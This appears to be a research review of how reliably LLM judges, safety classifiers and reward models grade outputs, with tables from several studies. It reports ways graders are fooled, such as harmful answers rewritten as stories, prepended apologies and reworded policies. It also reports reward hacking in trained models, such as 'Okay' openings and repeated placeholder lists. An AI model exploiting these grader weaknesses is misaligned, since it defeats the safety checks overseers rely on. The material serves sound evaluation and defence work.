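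At first the researchers agreed on which of two proposals was better only 53% of the time, barely more than chance. For the benchmark, Baig and colleagues kept 92 pairs in which one researcher was strongly confident after discussion and had scored the two proposals at least two points apart. They estimate that other researchers agree with that researcher's preference in 77% of these pairs. The best model, Claude Fable 5, chose the preferred proposal in 60%, and nearly all the others scored within the range expected from guessing. Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, among the strongest models available for general agent work, were near 50%.

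The tested models were released between about October 2025 and August 2026, and the later ones did not clearly do better than the earlier ones. With 92 pairs, each score is uncertain by about 10 points either way, so the test can't rank the models reliably. Still, the lack of a clear upward trend is striking because the same generations of models improved enormously in mathematics and coding.

The models' mistakes were partly systematic. Opus 4.6 had written three proposals for each of 45 motivating questions. Baig and colleagues told both the researchers and the models not to dwell on how well a proposal answered its question, but the models still did. Fable 5 was right on 69% of the 74 pairs whose proposals came from different questions. Its overall score of 60% implies that it was right on only a quarter of the 18 pairs that shared a question. Removing the question from the prompt raised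 the models' accuracy on those 18 pairs by 17 points on average. Swapping the order of the two proposals also changed some models' stated probabilities by up to 25 points.

Extra reasoning raised Fable 5's accuracy from 48% to 60%, but no other tested model improved with it in both formats that Baig and colleagues tried. Showing the models examples of the researchers' preferences had mixed results. Judging by their explanations, the models often seemed to use the examples to learn which techniques a particular researcher liked.

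Language models can grade some expert material. In the RAND comparison, GPT-4.1 graded biology answers at least as accurately as non-experts did, using a scale with a description of each score. The researchers in *TASTE* had a rubric too, but it couldn't settle much of what they were judging, such as whether a technique would work or a question was worth asking. A grader of dangerous chemistry might have to check an answer against a known list of steps, which is like the biology task, or decide whether an unfamiliar route would work, which is closer to *TASTE*.

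### Which differences do the most damage

These studies use different measures and mixtures of outputs, so an accuracy of 57% in one and 76% in another can't be compared directly. Comparisons within a study are more informative because the judges and most of the conditions stay the same. In these comparisons, the question the grader has to answer matters more than the language or length of the output. Moving from English to Telugu reduced agreement between judges, but moving from violence to financial advice eliminated it. On the same desktop records, one judge was nearly as good as people at recognising completion but much worse than them at judging feasibility.

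The evidence on language is mixed. LeVine and colleagues found that a reward model became clearly less accurate on translated summaries, but that model was small and trained on English comparisons, whereas Vishnubhotla and colleagues used large multilingual judges. Language may therefore matter most for small fine-tuned graders, which include many safety classifiers. None of the five translations came from a native writer, and slang or local references could cause errors that don't show up in tests on translated text.

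The studies also disagree about whether a better model solves the problem. On phone records, the choice of model often made a large difference. With more reasoning, GPT-5.6 Sol became much better at recognising completed subgoals but worse at recognising infeasible ones. On research proposals, most of the strongest models did no better than guessing. A better model seems to help when the judge has to find evidence that is in the record, but much less when it has to detect that something is missing or supply a standard that nobody has written down.

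It is hard to predict even whether a grader will mostly raise false alarms or mostly miss risky outputs. Claude 3.5 Sonnet produced 112 false alarms and 2 misses on assistants with memory, while the small judge in the pragmatics pilot recognised none of the risky outputs. On phones, the direction of the errors depended on the judge model. An evaluator who uses an error rate from one of these studies to adjust a result from another evaluation could easily move the result the wrong way.

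## Testing whether the grader reacts to wording instead of content

When a grader makes more mistakes on one model's outputs than on another's, the outputs usually differ in subject, difficulty, length and style at once, so comparing the two sets can't show which difference is responsible. In an invariance test, the evaluator takes outputs that the grader has already scored and changes one feature of each, for example by turning paragraphs into a list. People then confirm that the correct label is still the same. If the grader gives the rewritten output a different verdict, either the rewrite affected the verdict or the grader's verdicts on that output vary even without a rewrite.

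### Counting changed verdicts

To separate these two causes, Weng, Feng and Xie (2026), in *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, subtract the rate at which verdicts change on identical input:

excess flip rate = share of verdicts that change after the rewrite − share that change on an identical rerun

They estimate the second term by running each input three times and counting how many of the three pairs of verdicts disagree. One of their judges, GPT-5.4 mini, changed 6.8% of its verdicts on identical reruns and 7% to 9% after each kind of rewrite. Without the rerun figure for comparison, it would have looked like the least stable judge in the main study.

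A judge can give different verdicts on the same input even at temperature zero, the setting meant to remove randomness. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant (2025), in *Safer or Luckier?*, found that between 0% and 5.7% of verdicts changed on a rerun, depending on the judge. They attribute this partly to the way servers group requests, which slightly alters the arithmetic and can change a close verdict. The changes mostly cancelled out, so overall results moved by less than one percentage point. Rerun noise therefore affects a count of changed verdicts much more than an average.

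By Weng and colleagues' formula, the test needs about 185 outputs to detect an excess of 5 percentage points over a rerun rate of 5%, and about 477 to detect an excess of 3 points.

The practical effect of a grader's reaction to form depends on how common that form is, which an excess flip rate doesn't measure. Suppose a grader's sensitivity is 24 points lower on answers written as stories. If stories make up 5% of the harmful outputs, its overall sensitivity falls by about 1 point, but if they make up half, it falls by 12. A new model's outputs may also be longer, more apologetic and more story-like at the same time, and the combined effect may not equal the sum of the separate effects.

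### The same answers as lists, news reports and stories

*Know Thy Judge* (Eiras, Zemour and colleagues, 2025) tested four safety classifiers on 100 outputs, half of them harmful, from a public collection with human labels. A language model rewrote each output three times, as a bulleted list, a news report and a story. Human labels for the rewritten versions, given without access to the original labels, matched the originals at least 99% of the time. In the table, the first number in each cell is how many of the 50 harmful outputs the classifier missed, and the second is how many of the 50 harmless ones it marked as harmful.

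| Classifier | Original | Bulleted list | News report | Story |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | 6 / 11 | 7 / 8 | 12 / 10 | 18 / 7 |
| ShieldGemma | 25 / 5 | 24 / 5 | 26 / 4 | 35 / 2 |
| WildGuard | 1 / 6 | 1 / 5 | 1 / 5 | 6 / 3 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 2 / 6 | 1 / 6 | 2 / 8 | 1 / 9 |

Stories caused the most errors. The HarmBench classifier's false negative rate rose from 0.12 to 0.36, so it missed 12 more of the 50 harmful outputs. ShieldGemma missed 10 more and WildGuard 5 more, while the number Llama Guard missed hardly changed. Bulleted lists improved every classifier's accuracy by only one or two outputs in 100, which could easily be chance.

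The three classifiers that missed more harm in stories also raised fewer false alarms, so part of the change is a general shift towards labelling outputs "harmless". This shift accounts for most of the change in WildGuard, whose Youden's J fell only from 0.86 to 0.82, and a different threshold for stories might correct it. The HarmBench classifier's J fell from 0.66 to 0.50, which suggests it also became worse at telling harmful stories from harmless ones.

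This could easily distort a comparison between two attacks. Suppose one attack tends to produce stories and the other tends to produce lists, and half of the outputs from each are harmful. With the error rates in the table, the HarmBench classifier would give the first attack a success rate of 39% and the second a success rate of 51%.

Fifty harmful outputs is a small sample, so WildGuard's 5 extra misses could be due to chance. Eiras and colleagues also didn't report how often a classifier's verdict changes when it is rerun on the same output, though such changes alone are unlikely to explain 12 extra misses. A bigger limitation is that turning an answer into a story changes several things at once. In the published example, a plain list of ways to infiltrate a government agency becomes a long narrative with characters and dialogue. The classifier could be reacting to the length, the figurative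 language or the way the instructions are scattered through the text. Eiras and colleagues also found that deliberately manipulating the outputs could make some classifiers miss every harmful one.

Reward models have the same weakness. *reWordBench* (2025) rewrote their inputs in ways that preserved the meaning or the correct ranking, and found that leading reward models' accuracy sometimes fell well below chance. Training a reward model to give paraphrases similar scores roughly halved the drop in accuracy on one difficult set of conversations.

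### Apologies and longer answers

Chatbots usually apologise when they refuse, so a grader might use an apology as a shortcut for judging safety. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant tested this on 11 general language models used as judges, with 2,303 pairs of answers to safety-related requests. The judges had to choose the safer answer in each pair or call a tie.

Their first test paired each answer with a copy that began with an apology and a statement that the chatbot couldn't respond. The rest of the copy was unchanged, so they counted a tie as the correct verdict. Nine of the 11 judges favoured the apologetic copy, by margins ranging from 39 percentage points to 97 for GPT-4 Turbo. Command R favoured the original by 49 points, and Command R Plus almost always called a tie.

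Even a very slight preference can produce a margin of 97 points when two answers are otherwise identical, because it can decide every comparison. The second test was more realistic because it used answers from two different models. Adding the apology to all of one model's answers raised that model's win rate by 15 points with GPT-4 Turbo as the judge and lowered it by 8 with Command R. A 15-point gain is still enough to reverse many rankings, and a model that apologises before complying would get it without being any safer.

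Making answers longer had little effect. When a language model lengthened the answers while keeping their meaning, win rates moved by less than 2.5 points. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant suggest that earlier studies found a stronger preference for long answers because the extra length in those studies may also have improved the answers. The order of the two answers mattered more than apologies or length, with shifts of up to 29 points, so the researchers averaged over both orders when testing the other features.

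No human reviewers checked the assumption that the edits left safety unchanged. That assumption is reasonable for a fixed sentence placed before an answer, but less so for a full rewrite. The judges tested are also old, and newer ones may no longer be biased towards apologies.

Agreement with human labels didn't reliably predict robustness to the edits. Larger models generally agreed more often than smaller ones from the same family, but they weren't consistently less sensitive. A majority vote among three judges with different biases reduced the effect of apologies and answer order but didn't eliminate it.

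### Edits that should change the verdict

A grader that marks every output harmless has an excess flip rate of zero, so an invariance test needs a companion test. In the companion test, each edit makes a harmless output harmful or a harmful output harmless, and the grader's verdict should change.

*Judge Reliability Harness* (Dev, Sloan and colleagues, 2026) describes a free tool from RAND that generates both kinds of edit. In the paper's trial on two benchmarks of harmful requests, four judges, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, mostly gave the expected verdict when the layout, wording or length of an output changed. But the trial used only ten outputs from each benchmark, so one wrong verdict moves a score by 10 points. The scores also compare each verdict with the expected label rather than with the judge's verdict on the unedited output, so a judge that was wrong both before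 and after the edit counts as unstable.

The trial also included logs of agents carrying out harmful tasks. A language model edited 16 logs so that they broke the grading criteria, and people corrected most of the edits. Claude Opus 4.5 caught 11 of the 16 violations, while the other three judges caught 14 each. Of 16 logs edited to meet the criteria, Opus judged 15 correctly. These samples are too small to rank the judges. However, Opus's five misses would not have appeared in a test limited to harmless edits.

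The companion test also matters when developers train a grader to be consistent. *Guarding the Meaning* (Pinneri and Louizos, 2025) measured how often paraphrases changed the verdicts of six safety classifiers. Half of the answers that the larger Llama Guard 3 confidently marked unsafe had at least one paraphrase that it marked safe. Of the answers it confidently marked safe, 0.25% had at least one paraphrase that it marked unsafe. These rates aren't comparable with an excess flip rate, because an answer counts if the verdict changes for just one of its many paraphrases, and because a small language model, not a person, checked that the meaning was the same.

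They then trained each classifier to give all paraphrases of an answer the same score. Using the group's average score as the target often produced the fewest changed verdicts, but partly by pushing scores towards "safe", and accuracy on a separate benchmark fell slightly. A target that allowed for lopsided groups of scores raised accuracy by about 1.6 points on average and still made verdicts much more stable. The improvement didn't carry over fully to styles missing from training, such as legal jargon and pirate talk. Among answers that the larger Llama Guard confidently marked safe, the share with a changed verdict rose from 6.5% to 10.0%.

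### Rewording the safety policy

A prompted judge reads its instructions along with the output, so a new wording of the safety policy is also an unfamiliar input. RAND's earlier comparison with human graders showed that rewriting a rubric can make a judge much worse, but those rewrites may have changed the rubric's meaning. Weng and colleagues kept the outputs fixed and had a language model rewrite the policy. They ruled out changes in meaning by using only rewrites that three people all judged equivalent in six respects, including scope, exceptions and how severe an action must be to count as unsafe.

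The outputs were up to 500 agent logs from two safety benchmarks. Some rewrites changed the grammar of the policy, and others replaced words with synonyms. Others moved exceptions to the front, for example by turning a ban on sharing private information without verified authorisation into a statement that sharing is acceptable with authorisation and a violation without it.

| Judge | Changed on identical rerun | Excess, all equivalent rewrites | Excess, exceptions moved |
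|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 mini | 6.8% | 1.1% | 2.7% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.7% | 3.6% | 6.4% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 5.0% | 3.5% | 9.1% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1.1% | 7.6% | 6.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6.3% | −0.8% | −0.8% |

Moving exceptions had the largest effect on three of the four smaller judges, changing up to 9.1% of their verdicts beyond the share that changed when identical input was rerun. Gemini reacted most to changes in grammar, with an excess of 10.4% when unreadable answers are excluded and 26.6% when each is counted as a changed verdict. GPT-5.6 Sol, the only frontier model tested, showed no excess, though its verdicts on identical input disagreed about one time in 16.

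Weng and colleagues also replaced a strict policy with a lenient one covering the same subjects. This changed 32% to 71% of verdicts, almost always from unsafe to safe. DeepSeek changed 70.5% of its verdicts when the policy became more lenient and at most 9.1%, above its rerun rate, when only the wording changed. These results don't support the paper's conclusion that judges react to meaningful and meaningless changes with comparable strength.

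If two organisations word the same policy differently, even the smaller effect may account for a few points of difference between their reported rates. Using one wording for every evaluated model removes much of this problem, although the wording could still affect some models' rates more than others'.

Choosing a judge that did well in someone else's test gives limited protection. When Weng and colleagues repeated the experiment with a differently structured policy, GPT-5.4 mini went from the lowest excess of the four smaller judges to the highest, at 6.1%, while Claude Haiku 4.5 fell from 3.6% to 0.5%. Evaluators need to run the test on the policy their evaluation will use.

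### Whether ambiguous cases explain the changes

If the grader's verdicts change mainly on borderline outputs that people also disagree about, the changes may reflect reasonable uncertainty rather than a fault in the grader.

One of the two benchmarks gives each log two human labels, one under a strict standard and one under a lenient standard. Weng and colleagues call a log clear if the two labels match. For the four smaller judges, between 18% and 43% of all changed verdicts occurred on clear logs after an equivalent rewrite. They treat this range as an upper bound because some rewrites move an exception, which may shift the policy's emphasis. Without those rewrites, the range is 15% to 34%. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the share was 31%, which they count as a remaining failure.

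These shares are weak evidence because equivalent rewrites of clear logs made up much of the test. For most of the judges, about two thirds of the logs with both labels were clear, and three of the five main kinds of rewrite were equivalent. If changed verdicts were spread randomly across the rewrites, about 40% would therefore fall on equivalent rewrites of clear logs. GPT-5.6 Sol's 31% is compatible with ordinary rerun noise, especially as it showed no excess flips overall.

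The excess flip rate on clear logs is a better test of whether ambiguity explains the effect. It was 2.7% for GPT-5.4 mini, 3.3% for Claude Haiku 4.5, 3.7% for DeepSeek and 6.5% for Gemini's readable answers, all larger than chance would explain. For the first three, the excess on ambiguous logs was at most 1.1 points higher, so ambiguity can't account for most of the effect in these judges. Some "clear" logs may still have been unclear under the judges' policy, which differed from the one the human labellers used.

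Weng and colleagues propose that evaluators publish such results in a Judge Card. The card records the judge's exact version, the test date, the policy, the outputs tested, the settings and the rerun rate. It also lists the excess flip rate for each kind of rewrite, the response to stricter and more lenient policies, the share of changes on clear cases, and the number of unreadable answers. Most of this is easy to report and would let readers tell whether a difference between two models is larger than the effect of wording.

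The card also combines the results into a score from 0 to 1, which is less useful than the separate figures. GPT-5.6 Sol scores 0.54 ("fragile") and GPT-5.4 mini scores 0.70 ("moderate"), even though rewording affected GPT-5.6 Sol less. GPT-5.6 Sol's whole deduction comes from the 31% share on clear cases.

### New information and new definitions of harm

A grader may also fail to react to a change when it should. *Safety Is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* (Alloula, Licini and colleagues, 2026) tested whether 13 graders, three of them specialised safety models, would use new information and follow a changed definition of harm. In most of the tests, the graders judged users' requests, but the results were similar when they judged chatbots' responses.

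One test of how graders handle new information used 194 English requests containing slang or references to events from after July 2024, close to many of the graders' training cutoffs. Adding a short explanation of the unfamiliar term raised the average F1 score by 0.06, while irrelevant explanations made almost no difference. In a second collection, covering four other languages, explanations of regional terms gave no consistent benefit, probably because most of the graders' training had already covered the terms. An evaluator can therefore fill some gaps in a grader's knowledge without retraining it.

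The graders adapted less well to changes in the definition. One new policy treated every mention of self-harm as safe and every mention of sexual content as unsafe. Another treated any mention of a listed subject as unsafe, even neutral information. On the multilingual requests, the graders changed about 5% of their verdicts on average when they should have changed more than 15%. Removing the definition left accuracy almost the same, which suggests that the graders had been applying a standard learned in training. High agreement with people under a conventional policy is therefore not evidence that a grader applies the policy it is given.

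When Alloula and colleagues asked graders to answer "category 1" or "category 2" instead of "unsafe" or "safe", the graders changed more than twice as many verdicts in response to the new policies. The researchers infer that the idea of safety makes graders keep applying the standard they learned. But the neutral instructions also spelled out the rule for each subject separately, so the labels were not the only difference. The additional changes were not always correct. Balanced accuracy fell from 68% to 49%, about the level of guessing, for multilingual responses under the policy that made every mention unsafe, but rose from 58% to 68% for multilingual requests under the other policy.

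These results seem to conflict with those of Weng and colleagues, whose judges changed a third or more of their verdicts when the policy became more lenient. But Weng and colleagues told the judges to lean towards "safe" in borderline cases, while Alloula and colleagues changed which subjects counted as harmful. The lenient policy also changed 30% to 68% of the smaller judges' verdicts on clear logs, which should have stayed the same because the human labels did. The judges may respond too strongly to general instructions about leniency and too weakly to specific rules that conflict with their training.

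An evaluator with an unusual policy should therefore test the grader on outputs that would get different labels under that policy and a conventional one. If the labels differ on only 5% of outputs, a grader that ignores the evaluator's policy can still score 95% by applying the conventional one.

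## Grading outputs that were selected or trained to score well

In most of the tests described so far, nobody used the grader's scores to decide which outputs to keep, but people often do in practice. A tester may make a hundred attempts at a harmful request and keep the answer that scores highest for harm, and a developer may train a model to write answers that a reward model scores highly. Both procedures favour outputs that the grader overrates, even if nobody intends this.

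Part of the effect is simple statistics. Suppose a grader's score is an output's true quality plus an independent random error, and both follow bell curves of the same width. An output that scores 2 points above average is then, on average, only 1 point better than average, and the other point is luck. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give the general formula, in which Var is the variance:

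expected quality above average = score above average × Var(quality) / (Var(quality) + Var(error))

If this were the only effect, a higher score would still mean a better output, though by less than the score indicates. But strong selection also picks outputs unlike any in the grader's training data, where the link between score and quality can weaken or reverse. For example, if a reward model uses length as a proxy for quality, selecting for its score favours ever longer answers, even after extra length stops helping.

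High accuracy on ordinary outputs does little to prevent a grader from overrating outputs that were selected or trained to score well. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) points out that a reward model can be accurate on average over the comparisons people labelled, while optimisation concentrates on the outputs where its scores are much too high.

The direction of a harm grader's errors depends on what people select for. Testers who search for successful attacks keep outputs that score as harmful, so they collect false alarms. Developers who train a model to be safe reinforce outputs that score as harmless, so they also reinforce harmful outputs that the grader misses.

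### How false alarms accumulate over repeated draws

Standard evaluations count an attack on a request as successful if the grader flags any of the outputs drawn for it. Suppose the model's N outputs are all harmless and the grader's false positive rate is f. The chance of at least one false alarm is

1 − (1 − f)^N

| False positive rate | 1 draw | 10 draws | 100 draws | 10,000 draws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
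| 1% | 1% | 9.6% | 63% | almost 100% |
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% | almost 100% |
| 0.01% | 0.01% | 0.1% | 1.0% | 63% |

A grader with a specificity of 99% would report a 63% attack success rate after 100 draws per request, even if the model never gave a harmful answer. Keeping only the highest-scoring output doesn't lower this rate, because the highest score passes the cutoff whenever any score does.

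The formula assumes that false alarms are independent and equally likely on every draw. In practice, answers to the same request resemble each other, so some requests produce many false alarms and others none. Suppose the average rate is 1%, but all the false alarms come from a tenth of the requests, on which the grader wrongly flags 10% of outputs. After 100 draws, nearly all of those requests have at least one false alarm, so the reported success rate is 10% instead of the formula's 63%. If all 100 outputs for each request were identical, the reported rate would be 1%. An evaluator who knows only the average false positive rate therefore gets something closer to a worst-case estimate than a prediction from the formula.

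More draws also produce more outputs that are actually harmful, so a rise in success rate with N isn't all error. But the grader becomes much worse at distinguishing requests that produced a harmful output from those that didn't. A grader with 95% sensitivity and 99% specificity on single outputs has a Youden's J of 0.94. With 100 independent draws per request, it correctly passes only 37% of the requests that produced no harmful output. It flags 98% of the requests that produced exactly one, sometimes because it mistook a harmless output for a harmful one. These rates give a J of about 0.35 for whole requests, so a true difference of 10 points between two models would appear as 3.5.

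Comparing attacks that make different numbers of attempts is even less reliable. If a model never complied, this grader would still give a one-attempt attack a success rate of 1% and a 100-attempt attack a success rate of up to 63%.

### Success rates adjusted for precision

In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, the human audit of safety graders under attack, the researchers multiplied each attack's reported success rate by the grader's precision. Best-of-N, an attack that relies on repeated sampling, had the highest reported success rate on the smallest model, Gemma 3 1B, but the lowest after this adjustment.

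That reversal comes from one small model, and multiplying by precision is only a rough correction when a request has several flagged outputs. Still, the arithmetic of repeated draws predicts such a reversal, and anyone who saw only the reported rates would have ranked the attacks wrongly.

The audit also found that a single flagged output from Best-of-N gave little confidence that the model had produced anything harmful. The researchers recommend collecting several flagged outputs per request. If each flag has probability q of being right, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of k flags is right is 1 − (1 − q)^k. At the audit's overall precision, one flag gives about 22% confidence, five give about 70%, and it takes 13 to reach 95%.

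This advice has two weaknesses. If the grader keeps making the same mistake on similar answers, 13 flags may be one error repeated 13 times. Also, a tester who keeps drawing until there are 13 flags will eventually get them from any model. With a false positive rate of 1%, a model that never complies would produce 13 false alarms in about 1,300 draws, so a count of flags means little without the number of draws. Having a person read a few of the flagged outputs for each request usually provides better evidence than collecting more flags.

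As each attack progressed, human ratings of harm stayed largely flat, rather than rising as one might expect, and the graders became no more accurate. However, the audit's sample left out most refusals, so an attack that became better at avoiding refusals would also show flat ratings.

### Over-optimising a reward model

Training against a grader repeats the selection many times. The model writes several answers to a prompt, the grader scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. The next answers come from the changed model, so any feature the grader overrates becomes more common. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a reward model that accidentally learned to give high scores to apologies. The model in training apologised more and more, and the training run collapsed.

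Gao and colleagues made the standard measurements of this effect, known as over-optimisation. Human labels would have cost too much, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human labellers. It labelled 100,000 comparisons, which they used to train and validate smaller reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a language model against one of the smaller reward models and scored the results with the large one. The smaller model's score kept rising, while the large model's score rose and then fell.

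The researchers found one formula for best-of-n sampling and another for reinforcement learning. In best-of-n sampling, the language model writes n answers and the reward model picks the highest-scoring one. Reinforcement learning uses the reward model's scores to train the language model.

best-of-n: true score = d × (α − β × d)

reinforcement learning: true score = d × (α − β × log d)

The true score is measured relative to the starting model's average. The distance d is the square root of the KL divergence, which measures how far the new outputs have moved from what the starting model would write. The constant α reflects how much the optimisation helps at first, and β reflects how quickly the reward model's errors outweigh that gain. The best-of-n curve is a parabola that peaks at d = α / 2β and returns to the starting score at twice that distance. The reinforcement learning curve declines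 more gently, returning to the starting score at about 2.7 times its peak distance.

For best-of-n, the KL divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n, which grows slowly, from about 5.9 for 1,000 answers to about 10 for 60,000. Gao and colleagues chose their formula using data up to 1,000 answers, then tested it successfully up to 60,000.

Larger reward models and more training comparisons reduced the decline, but below about 2,000 comparisons the reward models were hardly better than chance. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) gives a formula that includes the amount of preference data. The formula explained 97% to 99% of the variation in experiments where a model with 70 billion parameters took the place of human labellers. Such formulas can help a developer decide how far to optimise, but they leave out human labellers' mistakes, which a reward model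 trained on their labels can reproduce.

### A training grader checked against a stronger one

Prompted judges have the same problem when developers use them as reward models. *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) trained Qwen3-8B to answer medical questions. GPT-4o mini graded the answers against a checklist of about 30 criteria per question, and the reward was the weighted share of criteria met. Every 20 steps, the researchers tested the model on 1,000 medical questions from a separate benchmark with criteria written by physicians. GPT-4o mini graded those answers, and so did Claude Sonnet 4.6, a stronger model that cost 20 times as much and was not used in training.

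Both scores rose at first. Sonnet's score peaked at 31.2% near step 240 and then declined, while GPT-4o mini's rose to 72%. The gap between them grew from 29 to 44 points. On a second task, answering research questions in science, Sonnet's score had fallen about 22 points from its peak by step 600.

By then, GPT-4o mini's verdicts on the medical answers were nearly useless. If Sonnet's verdicts are taken as correct, GPT-4o mini accepted 95% of the criteria that the answers met, but also 81% of those they didn't meet. (These figures cover only criteria that earn points.)

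Yang and colleagues correctly argue that a constant bias in either grader could not make one score fall while the other rises. But Sonnet's bias may not be constant, since answers from late in training could also be unlike the data Sonnet was trained on. The decline still appears to be real, because the late answers consisted largely of repeated headers and placeholder lists, and every late science answer reached the length limit.

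The proposed remedy, rubric dropout, removes a random 30% to 50% of the criteria from the reward at each training step. All answers to the same question are scored on the same remaining criteria, so their scores stay comparable. Evaluation always uses the full checklist. A stock phrase or layout that satisfies one criterion then earns a reward only on some steps, while a better answer tends to score well whichever criteria remain. The table gives Sonnet's scores in per cent.

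| Criteria dropped | Medical, peak | Medical, steps 400–600 | Science, peak | Science, steps 400–600 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.2 | 28.2 | 67.5 | 50.4 |
| About 30% | 30.9 | 29.2 | 69.4 | 56.8 |
| About 50% | 31.5 | 30.1 | 69.8 | 57.4 |

Dropping half the criteria raised the late score by about 2 points on the medical task and 7 on the science task. This slowed the decline but didn't stop it, and the science score still fell 16 points from its peak. Dropping 60% of the criteria on the medical task gave a slightly lower late score than dropping none, perhaps because too few remained to cover everything that matters. Dropping near-duplicate criteria together helped a little more, by 0.8 points on the medical task and 1.5 on the science task.

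The 2-point gain on the medical task may be chance. Nearly every result comes from a single training run, but the researchers ran one setting twice, a smaller model on the medical task with half the criteria dropped. The two runs scored 26.2 and 23.1 late in training, a difference larger than the gain. The 7-point gain in science is harder to attribute to chance. Dropout also barely changed the peak score on the medical task, so a developer who monitored training with a stronger grader and stopped at the peak would have done about as well without dropout.

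### Refreshing the grader with the current model's outputs

Since training moves the outputs away from the grader's training data, one remedy is to label some of the new outputs and retrain the grader on them. Gao and colleagues calculated that, with reinforcement learning, dividing a total training distance d into k equal rounds, with a new reward model for each, would raise the final score by β × d × log k compared with a single round. This assumes that α and β stay the same in every round and that distances add up. Under the formula, going from two rounds to four helps only as much as going from one to two.

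*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) tested the idea with small models over four rounds, again using a larger reward model in place of people. Each round narrowed the gap between the reward model's score and the true score, but most methods gained little after the third. Training each new reward model on the comparisons from all rounds worked better than using only the latest. Restarting the language model from its original version each round was safest, because a model that had already over-optimised was hard to repair. Some over-optimisation remained after four rounds with every method tested.

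*The Flip Side of RLHF* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tests a way to update a reward model without fresh labels, which are expensive. During training, the reward model also learned to predict the average score for each prompt. It was then updated using answers that scored well above that average as good examples and answers that scored well below it as bad ones. Its average accuracy on six benchmarks rose from 76.0% to 77.3%, compared with 76.4% after more training on existing comparisons.

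The gain is small and was measured on fixed benchmarks, which don't test how well a reward model withstands optimisation. Chatbots trained with the improved reward model won somewhat more comparisons, but another language model judged those comparisons. The method is also inherently limited because the reward model learns from its own labels. If it confidently overrates apologies, it will label apologetic answers as good examples and learn the error more firmly.

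Retraining on known failures can also disappoint. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026) trained one model to reply to counselling patients and another to write stories, each with its own reward model. The scores given by the reward models kept rising while scores on outside benchmarks fell. By the end, about 60% of the counselling replies began with "Okay", and almost every story contained the word "galactic".

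For the counselling task, the researchers listed the bad habits that had emerged and built about 15,000 new comparisons in which the preferred reply had none of them. They retrained the reward model on these and the original 30,000 or so. Its accuracy on the test set rose only from 78.48% to 78.61%. When they used it to train a counselling model, the benchmark score again rose and then fell, and most of the bad habits were new.

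This doesn't contradict Wolf and colleagues, who collected new labels in every round. Baldo and colleagues retrained once, and people didn't label the new comparisons. An automated judge identified the bad habits, and the old reward model's scores helped choose the preferred replies. The experiment shows that correcting a list of known errors doesn't protect a grader against new ones, and that accuracy on a fixed test set isn't enough to tell whether the grader will stay accurate on outputs selected or trained to score well.

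A method that kept adding corrections during training worked better. Every five steps, a second language model read 32 recent outputs and could propose one new penalty for a habit that the reward model seemed to favour. A judge then deducted points from any output that showed the habit. Late in training, the counselling score was 3.84 with the penalties and 3.39 without them, and the writing score was 60.8 with them and 56.0 without. The method can only penalise habits that have already appeared, and it still depends on a language model to recognise them.

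### Rules for evaluators

The reported result should come from a different grader than the one that supplied the training signal, preferably one with a different base model and different training data. In the counselling experiment, GLM 5.2 both proposed the penalties and graded the benchmark, which could have favoured the penalised version. Baldo and colleagues therefore repeated the grading with other judges. With Kimi K3 as the judge, the late scores were 4.05 with penalties and 3.59 without, so the advantage didn't depend on using GLM 5.2 as the judge.

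Using the separate grader to choose when to stop training also favors versions of the model that it overrates. If a developer grades 30 saved versions and keeps the one with the highest score, that score will, on average, be slightly too high. This effect is much weaker than that of training against a grader, and grading the chosen version again on new prompts removes most of it.

People should label outputs from late in training, including outputs from the final version of the model. Suppose that 10% of a model's outputs are harmful before safety training and the grader catches 95% of the harmful ones. After training against that grader, 5% are harmful, but the grader catches only 30% of them. Ignoring false alarms, the reported rate falls from 9.5% to 1.5%, a drop of 84%, although the true rate has only halved. Someone using labels from the start of training would still estimate the grader's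 sensitivity at 95%. The late sample must include plenty of outputs the grader did not flag, because the harmful outputs that remain after this kind of training are among them.

Evaluators who sample repeatedly should report how many outputs they drew per request and whether one flagged output was enough to count as a success. They should also report the share of individual outputs that the grader flagged, which doesn't grow with the number of draws. When comparing models or attacks, they should use the same number of draws for each, and have people read at least one flagged output from every request they count as a success.

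## Flagging outputs the grader may misjudge when no human labels exist

An evaluator with 10,000 new outputs and no labels has to choose a few hundred for people to read first. The grader's confidence, disagreement among several graders, and each output's distance from the training examples can all help, because computing them doesn't require labels. Each measure assumes something about how graders fail, and that assumption is least likely to hold on unfamiliar outputs.

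### The grader's own confidence

Most safety classifiers give their verdict as a single word. Before choosing it, the model assigns a score z to each possible word, and these scores give a probability:

probability of "unsafe" = e^z(unsafe) / (e^z(unsafe) + e^z(safe))

The classifier's confidence is the probability it assigns to the verdict it chose. Low confidence helps find errors only if the classifier tends to be less confident when it is wrong.

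Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation*, compared confidence with accuracy for nine safety classifiers on 12 benchmarks. They sorted verdicts into bins by confidence and calculated the expected calibration error:

calibration error = sum over bins of (bin's share of verdicts) × |accuracy in the bin − average confidence in the bin|

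Suppose 800 of 1,000 verdicts have an average confidence of 98% but only 88% are right, and the other 200 have an average confidence of 70% and 65% are right. The calibration error is 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 5, or 9 points.

On model responses, the classifiers' average errors ranged from 11.4 to 28.0 points, mostly because the classifiers were overconfident. The HarmBench classifier's error was 15.1 points on HarmBench's responses and 52.5 on WildGuard's. Part of that gap may come from a difference in definitions. The classifier checks whether an output carries out the request, which a helpful answer to a harmless request also does.

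The researchers also split HarmBench's validation set by the model that wrote each response. The table shows calibration error in points for four of the classifiers, with a simple average over the ten response models.

| Classifier | Lowest | Highest | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard | 10.5 (Llama 2) | 49.4 (Solar) | 31.7 |
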